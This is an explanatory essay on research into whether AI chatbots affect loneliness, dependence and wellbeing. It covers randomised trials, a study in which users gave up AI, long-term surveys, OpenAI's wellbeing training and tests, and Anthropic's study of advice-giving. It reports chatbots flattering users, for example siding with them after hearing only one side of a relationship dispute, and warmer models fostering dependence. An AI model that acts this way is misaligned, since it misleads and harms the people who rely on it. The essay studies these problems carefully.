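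In the October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes. The trial could still have missed small effects. With about 327 people using each version of ChatGPT, a simple comparison of two versions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores would raise that chance somewhat.

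In the March 2025 version, people who used ChatGPT by voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people who used it by text for similar amounts of time. OpenAI's announcement linked brief voice use with better wellbeing and prolonged daily use with worse wellbeing. It also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users.

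Comparing people with similar usage can undo the benefit of randomisation, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and the version they were assigned may have influenced that choice. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with an open-ended task.

Suppose the engaging voice leads many people to talk for an hour a day, but only very lonely people type to the text version for that long. Among people who used either version for an hour a day, the voice users would look less lonely even if the voice did nothing for them. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, so the revised finding of no significant effects is a better guide to how the conditions affected people.

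On the platform, voice conversations contained more emotional cues than text conversations. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud makes people more emotional. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but users did not clearly respond with more emotion.

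### Why heavier use can predict loneliness without causing it

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial and socialised less than those who spent less time with it. They also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. Most participants used ChatGPT for close to the required 140 minutes in total (five minutes a day for 28 days), but a few used it for far longer.

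These associations are fairly weak across the whole sample. The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in time account for about 5% of the variation in that change. The heaviest users showed clearer changes, with significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use.

Heavy users chose to use ChatGPT more, just as some people chose to follow GPT-4o's advice, so random assignment did not cause these differences. Suppose 100 people who are equally lonely at the start join a similar trial. During the month, ten of them lose regular company, for instance because a flatmate moves out. Their loneliness rises by 0.5 points on the four-point scale whatever ChatGPT does, and nobody else's changes.

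The ten now have empty evenings, so eight of them become heavy users. Of the other 90 people, 12 become heavy users because they enjoy the conversations. The average changes in loneliness are then:

Heavy users: (8 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.20

Light users: (2 × 0.5) / 80 = 0.01

Heavier use predicts greater loneliness here, even though ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Random assignment would tend to spread the ten evenly between voice and text, which protects that comparison, but not between heavy and light use. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove the association, because everyone started at the same level.

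The association between heavy use and loneliness could even hide a benefit. If heavy users' average loneliness would have risen by 0.20 points without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT lowered each heavy user's loneliness by 0.10, their average would still rise by 0.10, compared with 0.01 for light users. Someone who looked only at the association would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had made heavy users lonelier.

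None of this shows that heavy use is harmless. Someone who talks to a chatbot all evening has less time for friends, and the association between longer use and less socialising remained after Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more, but that correlation was only −0.09. OpenAI reports that people with a stronger tendency to become attached in relationships, and people who saw the chatbot as a friend, were also more likely to experience negative effects. Researchers did not assign those traits either, so this association doesn't establish that the traits caused the effects.

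*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier over time. Measuring people repeatedly helps establish which change came first, but another event, such as a flatmate moving out, could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use. A trial could separate these explanations better, for example by randomly assigning half of the participants a daily limit on chatbot use.

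### No group without a chatbot

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start, and they also socialised less. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. A holiday or a change in the weather might have caused both.

The trial gives some evidence that the engaging voice was not much worse for people than text. It doesn't show whether either was better or worse than no chatbot, because the text group also used ChatGPT every day. Phang and colleagues list a no-chatbot group among the things they would add if they ran the trial again.

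Other researchers have included such a group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared chatbot users with people who played word games, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships over 21 days. In the trial of first-year students that Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the comparison group kept a journal. Neither study tested ordinary ChatGPT. Trials that ask people to give up AI come closer to showing how it affects its regular users.

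Even a trial with a group that used no chatbot might miss harm to a small minority. Suppose heavy emotional use harms 2% of users by half a standard deviation each and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average would change by only:

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations

A trial would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this, so Phang and colleagues encourage researchers to study the heaviest users directly. A trial of heavy users could be much smaller, but its results would not apply to occasional users.

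### Are these users dependent or addicted?

The trial's scales for dependence and problematic use come from research on unhealthy relationships and addiction. A high score on either is not a diagnosis, and researchers disagree about whether the evidence shows a disorder.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that addiction to chatbots is real. They analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums where people discussed their own addictive use of chatbots. Many of the accounts matched one or more of six common components of behavioural addiction:

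- The activity dominates the person's thoughts.
- The person feels bad when they stop.
- The activity conflicts with other parts of life.
- The person tries to cut down and relapses.
- The person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- The person uses it to change their mood.

Some people described harm to their work, studies or relationships. One reported chest pain when not chatting with AI, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026). Another wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

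The researchers identified three patterns. Some people treat the chatbot as a close friend or romantic partner, some become absorbed in fictional worlds and role play, and some can't stop asking questions. The researchers link all three patterns to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. About 7% of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment.

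This is useful evidence against the claim that nobody suffers serious consequences, but it doesn't show how common such problems are. The researchers found the forums by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and looked for discussions that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it's unsurprising that the posts resembled addiction. Cohen points out in *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* that nobody assessed the writers clinically. Shen and colleagues themselves describe cases as relatively rare.

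A more sceptical review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots, and found that the evidence did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026) explains the review's strict definitions in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses the relationship as a secure base for exploring the world, and is upset by separation. Enjoying someone's company or talking to them often is not enough. Problematic use requires signs such as losing control, neglecting other priorities or continuing despite harm.

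The review was not exhaustive, and the team had lost the records of its original database search. It covered work only up to 2025, before the Reddit study appeared. A lack of convincing evidence in 12 studies doesn't mean that no one is addicted.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Reddit study shows that some people describe serious loss of control. Impram and colleagues ask whether research has established a distinct disorder, and such accounts are not enough to establish one. Both papers could be right if a few people have severe problems that researchers have not yet studied with clinical interviews and long follow-up.

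A widow might talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night because it comforts her. If she sleeps well and still sees her friends, her use is emotional and frequent, but she has none of the signs of problematic use. If she starts cancelling plans with friends to talk to it and fails each time she tries to cut down, she has several of those signs. She might spend the same number of hours on it in both cases, so researchers could not distinguish them from usage data alone.

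Questionnaires can also confuse emotional dependence with practical reliance. A programmer with no feelings for ChatGPT might still be anxious if it stopped working the day before a deadline. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales based on symptoms of other addictions may fail to separate the two. That might help explain why the early analysis of the OpenAI–MIT trial linked non-personal conversations with emotional dependence, though the link may have been due to chance.

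The wider research is still too weak to settle the dispute. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found that researchers lack a common framework for problematic AI use, and called for clearer definitions and more long-term or experimental studies. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 22 empirical papers on related subjects and rated the evidence as weaker in 16 and moderate in six.

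Gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises, is a useful standard. People with the disorder have impaired control over their gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. A four-week trial could detect early signs of such a pattern in chatbot users, but it could not show that it lasted.

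## What happens to loneliness when people start or stop using AI?

Everyone in the OpenAI–MIT trial used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues could not tell how people would have fared without it. One way to find out is to take AI away from people who already use it, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues did in an experiment in the early summer of 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026).

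### Two weeks without AI assistants

The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Few wanted it mainly for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group, which served as the control, could use AI again after that day, so the trial in effect compares giving up AI with using it as usual.

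The table shows how the two-week group differed from the control group, in standard deviations, after taking account of where each group started.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) | Not measured |
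| Emotional state | No significant effect | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Overall psychological wellbeing | No significant effect | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Sense of competence | No significant effect | +0.18 |
| Sense of autonomy | No significant effect | +0.18 |

The effect on loneliness is small. The average person in the two-week group was about as lonely as someone at the 46th percentile of the control group. The true effect during the two weeks could plausibly be from about −0.19 to −0.01.

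Participants also reported each day how many people they had dealt with and how long they had spent socialising. The gap between the groups widened on both measures over the fortnight. The widening gap in time spent socialising is the significant increase described in the paper's abstract. The average difference over the whole period fell just short of significance.

People who gave up AI were somewhat less lonely and saw more of other people, but they were not measurably happier. A hedonist would see little benefit in this, though someone who values friendship for its own sake would see more.

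### Asking a colleague instead of ChatGPT

The two-week group did not report working significantly longer than the control group. Longer working hours were one reason to expect the opposite result before the experiment, because people who finish work sooner with AI may spend the saved time with friends, and would lose some of that time without AI.

Zhao and colleagues propose that AI replaces small exchanges between people. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to cook doesn't call her mother for a recipe, and someone who uses it to think up ideas for a project doesn't stop at a colleague's desk. The call or the visit would have given them some company, even though they weren't looking for it. When the researchers blocked participants' access to AI, some went back to asking people.

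The participants' own accounts only partly support this. When asked at the end of the two weeks how their social interactions had changed, about 42% described an improvement and another 42% noticed little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people explicitly mentioned turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking out other people in general. Others mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%) or being more present in conversations (8.5%), which might also happen if they gave up a game or a social network. The question did not ask specifically about help, so 7.7% may be too low.

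The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiplied the effect of giving up AI on time spent socialising after one week by the association between that time and loneliness at the end. The result was −0.025 standard deviations (95% interval −0.057 to −0.001). The same calculation for satisfaction with social interactions gave −0.054.

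Random assignment supports only the first number in each calculation. Nobody was assigned to socialise more, so the second number could have other causes. For example, a participant whose old friend came to stay would have socialised more and felt less lonely, with or without ChatGPT. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so similar to loneliness that the link between them explains little. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it is best read as showing that their explanation fits the data.

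The effect of stopping on loneliness did not depend on how much people used AI each day. This fits less well with the idea that AI crowds out other people, since the heaviest daily users should then gain most from stopping. The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become a bigger part of their routines. That is plausible, but daily use was self-reported, and people often misjudge their screen time.

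### Paid volunteers who knew what they were giving up

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would have needed more, probably including some of the people most attached to AI, so the results may not apply to them.

People who stayed off AI for two weeks also received a larger bonus, $80, compared with $5.71 for the control group's single day. Both groups could earn another $22.25 for the surveys. Money might improve someone's mood a little, though the trial found no significant effect on mood.

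A bigger problem is that participants inevitably knew whether they had given up AI. Those who agreed to go two weeks without it, and answered daily questions about how many people they had dealt with, may have guessed what the study was about. They might then have made a point of having lunch with colleagues, or just remembered their lunches more readily. The control group also gave up AI, but only for one day, which is a weak match for two weeks. Paying the control group the same amount to give up something else, such as video streaming, would have made the comparison stricter.

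The results after the trial strengthen this doubt. The two-week group still reported using AI less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. Usage varied so much from person to person that the comparison could have missed a real reduction. Still, if people overstated how far they had cut down, they could also have overstated other improvements.

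More people also dropped out of the control group, which had less money at stake. By the end of the two weeks, 26% of the control group had left, compared with 14% of the two-week group. At the follow-up, 442 people answered, which was 66% of the control group and 76% of the two-week group. If contented people in the control group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would have looked lonelier than the group really was. Reweighting the data to account for who dropped out gave similar estimates for the end of the two weeks, but this corrects only for differences the researchers measured.

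OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. According to the paper, the team chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money, and OpenAI had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Such a grant would usually raise suspicions about results that favour the funder's product, but this result was unfavourable to ChatGPT.

These problems don't invalidate the result. Nearly a fifth of the people who remained in the two-week group broke the rules at some point, which would tend to make the effect of giving up AI look smaller than it is. The experiment is reasonable evidence that ordinary, practical use of AI makes some people slightly lonelier, but it is a single trial with a small effect and needs repeating.

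### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes either talking to a chatbot, chatting online with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by an average of 6.8 points after the chatbot and 7.1 after the stranger. It fell by 3.1 points after YouTube, narrowly short of statistical significance, and rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing.

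The people doing nothing had to sit without any device, person or pet, so the chatbot's better result is unsurprising. The comparison with YouTube is more useful but less certain, because the analysis included only 54 people who used the openly artificial chatbot and 37 who watched videos. People expected less relief from the chatbot than they got, so they were probably not just reporting what they had hoped for.

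In a second experiment, about 400 people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness fell after the conversations throughout the week, but the relief did not build up from day to day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes the relief as short-term.

Longer trials have found little or no lasting social benefit. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested Replika, a popular companion app, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how much it encouraged a relationship with the user, from cold and formal to warm and full of claims about its own feelings.

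| Trial | What people did | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano (183 people) | Used Replika or played word games for at least 10 minutes a day | 21 days | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (1,364 people) | Had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none | Three weeks | Less satisfaction with social life after the sycophantic chatbot than the neutral one, but no less time with others |
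| Kirk and colleagues (2,028 people) | Talked for 5–10 minutes each weekday to a more or less relationship-seeking chatbot | Four weeks | No significant difference in a combined score for loneliness and social connection |

The Replika trial was too small to reliably detect an effect as small as the one in the deactivation experiment. With about 78 people in each group at the end, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than four times the deactivation effect. The trial by Kirk and colleagues was far more precise, with an estimated effect of the warmer models on social health of 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10). But everyone in that comparison had a chatbot, so it shows that warmth made little difference and doesn't measure the effect of having a chatbot.

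Kirk and colleagues also found that warmer models left people in a better mood after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became sadder at the thought of the conversations ending, especially with the warmer models. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

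The researchers compare this with early signs of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, one extra person would show the pattern. Some of the sadness may reflect politeness or regret at the end of a month's routine, since it rose most in the final week. The sadness is still a reason to doubt that people keep using a companion only because it continues to help them.

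This trial also randomly assigned people to talk about either their feelings or politics. After a month, those who had discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm, partly because people who had only one conversation that month ended up with about the same emotional health. But that comparison is weak because those people came from a separate study and weren't randomly assigned.

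Stopping AI reduced loneliness, but starting to use a chatbot did not clearly increase it. This may be because the changes were very different in size. Ten minutes of Replika a day takes little time, and people could presumably go on asking ChatGPT for recipes and birthday present ideas. The deactivation experiment removed all of those uses at once, from people who had made them part of their lives.

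### Following users for a year

Each randomised comparison can show whether changing AI use affects loneliness, but only for the change its researchers assigned and over a few weeks. Surveys cover longer periods and more natural use, but they can't show whether AI use affects loneliness or the reverse.

The largest of these surveys, *Generative AI use and depressive symptoms among US adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026), covered more than 20,000 people at a single point in time and found that daily users of AI had more depressive symptoms. As with heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI–MIT trial, this link doesn't show which came first, and Ibrahim and colleagues also describe its direction as unclear.

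Folk and Dunn used a stronger design in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveying people four times over a year. Of their 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. At any given time, 26% to 30% used chatbots socially, a category that included asking for advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection, so the evidence for harm rests on the single question. Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that a passing feeling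 should respond to chatbot use sooner than someone's settled view of their social life. That is reasonable, but a single-question measure is also more affected by chance.

The surveys also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which might have caused both loneliness and chatbot use. According to Hedrih, major life events did not predict greater chatbot use. This rules out some obvious explanations, but a list of major events would miss gradual changes, such as two friends growing apart.

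*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Several of its researchers also worked on the deactivation experiment. People who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, after adjusting for how much they initially used them for companionship. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

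The estimated path from intense use to lower wellbeing, by way of less human contact, is the product of those two associations:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

This figure is tiny and gives little evidence about the direction of cause and effect. The researchers asked about time spent with others only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it fell before or after people's chatbot use rose. Someone who had drifted away from her friends might feel worse and talk to characters more as a result. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Most users did not return for the follow-up, and those who did had lower wellbeing and used the chatbots less intensively at the start than those who did not.

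### How relief and displacement can both occur

Suppose the woman with the job offer took it and now spends most evenings alone. Her loneliness is usually 40 on a 100-point scale. When she talks to a chatbot, it drops to 33 for the evening and is back at 40 by morning. A call to her sister would give her the same relief that evening. It would also lower her usual level by half a point, because her sister would ask about the new job next time and might plan a visit. If the chatbot replaces one call a week for eight weeks, her usual loneliness ends up higher than it would have been by:

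8 × 0.5 = 4 points

A researcher who measured her loneliness before and after each chat would see it fall by 7 points every time. She would not notice herself getting lonelier, since her usual level has stayed at 40. She is worse off only compared with how she would be if she had made the calls. If the chatbot had replaced television instead, she would have lost nothing.

This would explain why taking AI away could help, and why people feel better right after talking to a chatbot but are no less lonely weeks later. In the UBC trial, for example, students who texted each other became less lonely, but those who used a chatbot did not.

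It is unclear whether chatbots really replace the calls. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough, and expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Both would make a call less likely. But over three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others. In the Replika trial, chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company and support than word-game players after one and two weeks, though not after three. The best experimental evidence of displacement so far therefore concerns practical help from general assistants, where people may not realise they are giving up company.

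Displacement also matters less for someone who has nobody to call. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else but are a poor substitute for meals. She adds that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing, but such people may have been struggling before they started using them.

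Using a chatbot can also make people more likely to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them used AI to prepare for it, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The woman in the new city could similarly use her chatbot to work out how to tell her sister that she is lonely.

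## What changes when developers train models to protect wellbeing?

When a user says she is lonely, a chatbot may keep her chatting or encourage her to call her sister. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they trained their models to handle such conversations better.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. For emotional reliance, the company looked for signs that a user was attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

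OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in these conversations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating replies from different models. The company then post-trained GPT-5 to follow the guides and tracked progress against them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The updated model thanks the user, tells them it is there to add to what other people offer, not replace them, and asks why talking to it feels easier. It also offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud".

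The company changed the product as well as the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

### Three results for emotional reliance

OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| Measure | Conversations | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | More than 1,000 difficult ones | GPT-5 from August 2025 | Acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97% |
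| Clinicians' ratings | Difficult ones (507 replies) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from real use | Recent ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5 from August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guides |

The automated result counts good replies, while the other two count bad ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact automated scores, 50.7% and 97.6%, so unacceptable replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%:

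(49.3 − 2.4) / 49.3 = 0.95

Expressed in the same way, the three reductions are 95%, 42% and about 80%. They still can't be compared directly, because each is based on a different set of conversations and a different judge or older model.

The choice of older model should have made the clinicians' figure the larger one, because GPT-4o was the weaker baseline. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o. The October update then cut poor replies to signs of psychosis, mania and similar problems by an estimated 65% in real use. If both figures applied to the same conversations, the total reduction since GPT-4o would be:

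1 − (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.74

The clinicians found a reduction of only 39% in this area. The weaker baseline can't explain that, so the cause is more likely which conversations they saw or how they judged them.

The automated test probably exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each mishandle a different ten out of 100 conversations. On a test made up of the first model's ten failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good overall. The August version of GPT-5 scored about 50%, so the real bias was less extreme than in this example. OpenAI warns that error rates on the test do not represent ordinary use.

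The training seems to have changed the behaviour it targeted. Between August and October, GPT-5's score rose by 47 percentage points on emotional reliance and by 65 on the test for delusions, psychosis and mania. On the other 11 categories of disallowed content, such as harassment and extremism, the largest gain was 12.5 points and one score fell slightly. A general improvement in safety would not explain this gap, but the two tests with the large gains were also the only ones OpenAI built for the update.

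Results on self-harm vary with the test. On the same day, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved from 77% to 91% on one set of conversations, from 87% to 93% on another and from 81% to 89% on a third.

The estimate from real use avoids the problem of specially chosen conversations, but it leaves out the starting rate. An 80% fall could be from 10% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%. The estimate is also a before-and-after comparison, so changes in who used ChatGPT or what they wrote could have affected it.

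### What disagreement among clinicians implies

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. To see what that means, suppose most replies have a prevailing professional verdict, and each clinician departs from it 15% of the time. Two clinicians agree when both follow it or both depart from it:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

That is close to what OpenAI found. Disagreement on this scale makes an improvement look smaller than it is. Imagine that the prevailing verdict would reject 50% of an old model's replies and 10% of a new one's, a fall of 80%. A single clinician would reject:

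Old model: (0.50 × 0.85) + (0.50 × 0.15) = 0.50

New model: (0.10 × 0.85) + (0.90 × 0.15) = 0.22

The clinician's ratings would show a fall of only 56%. Some of the gap between the clinicians' figure and the other two could therefore be noise. But the automated grader may also have scored replies too highly for following the exact wording of the guides, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

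A score of 97% means that the grader found nearly all the replies acceptable under OpenAI's own rules. Given the disagreement, a typical clinician would probably object to many more than 3% of them.

The clinicians' ratings are still the most useful check on the automated score, because they don't depend on how a language model applies the rules. But they aren't fully independent, because clinicians from the same network helped define good replies. The evidence would be stronger if the ratings came from clinicians who had no part in the project and didn't know which model had written each reply.

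### How many people show these signs?

OpenAI also estimated how common such conversations are. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

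The groups overlap. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also counts implicit ones.

These estimates describe what people wrote and are not diagnoses. Small errors can also distort them greatly when a sign is rare. Suppose 500 out of a million users are over-attached and a classifier detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 900 of the other users, that adds about 1,100 people. It would then flag about 1,500 users in total, or 0.15%, which is three times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

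The weekly figure could also understate how many people are affected over a longer period, since someone who turns to ChatGPT after a divorce may show signs of attachment for two months and then stop. OpenAI's figures do not show whether a small group is attached all year or a much larger number of people are each attached for part of it.

### Later tests of OpenAI's models

OpenAI added the emotional-reliance and mental-health tests to its standard pre-release checks, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. A month later it reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher on them than earlier versions, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. But changes in the tests make it hard to follow the scores to the present.

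The company publishes most of these results in system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests. The table shows how the measure changed:

| Model tested | What OpenAI counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | Final replies that did not break its policies | GPT-5 from August 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026), in simulated conversations | All replies that did not break its policies | GPT-5.5 Instant from June 2026 |
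| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "Safe completions", meaning replies and actions that its policies allow | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The simulated users, like those in ImpactBench, try to draw the chatbot into a bad reply. This is a more demanding test than adding one reply to a fixed transcript, and it can reveal problems that build up over time. The score also depends on which replies are graded. If a chatbot encourages dependence in the third of ten replies but the other nine are acceptable, it passes when only the final reply is graded and scores 90% when every reply is.

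OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that, in tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the model it replaced on emotional reliance and mental health, but significantly worse on self-harm. In experiments with real users, the company saw no increase in undesirable replies in any of these areas. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult. But messages about suicide are so rare that the experiments with real users could also have missed a modest increase in bad replies to them. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

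The same document introduced separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI added protections for teenagers to GPT-6 Astra's post-training. The model should not take part in romantic role play with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage struggling teenagers to talk to parents, teachers or other people they trust.

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 tests. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, with a smaller gain on emotional reliance. The tests used difficult cases drawn from real conversations, so the results do not measure how often Astra fails teenagers in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran the tests with the protections for under-18s switched on, but a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult would not get those protections.

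OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test conversations all change. The 97% from October 2025 is therefore not a baseline for Astra. Readers can compare models tested side by side in the same card, but they cannot combine these comparisons across cards to measure progress over the year. OpenAI could measure that progress by having the same clinicians rate each new model's replies to a fixed set of conversations never used in training.

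A reply also passes these tests as long as it contains nothing OpenAI disallows. If a widow wrote that ChatGPT was the only one who understood her, a polite reply could pass even if it brought her no closer to seeing a friend.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a more everyday problem, Claude's tendency to agree too readily with people who ask for advice. It sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier found that roughly 6% of these, or 38,000, were from people asking what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

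About 27% of these conversations concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Relationship advice made up about 0.7% of all the conversations (12% of 6%). A study of ChatGPT cited by Zhao and colleagues used different categories and found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages.

Another automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

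Relationship conversations were much more common than spiritual ones, so they contributed more cases in total:

0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03

Sycophantic conversations about relationships made up 3% of all guidance conversations and a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic concentrated on relationships. In some of them, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

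The spirituality figure is harder to interpret. If someone asks whether a dream was a message from God, a reply that assumes their faith is true could look like flattery to one grader and respect to another. Skytland and colleagues, who argue that models avoid religious commitments, might want more of the replies that the grader used here marked down.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Anthropic suggests that this helps to explain why relationship advice was so often sycophantic, but if pushback has the same effect on every subject, the contribution is tiny:

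(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

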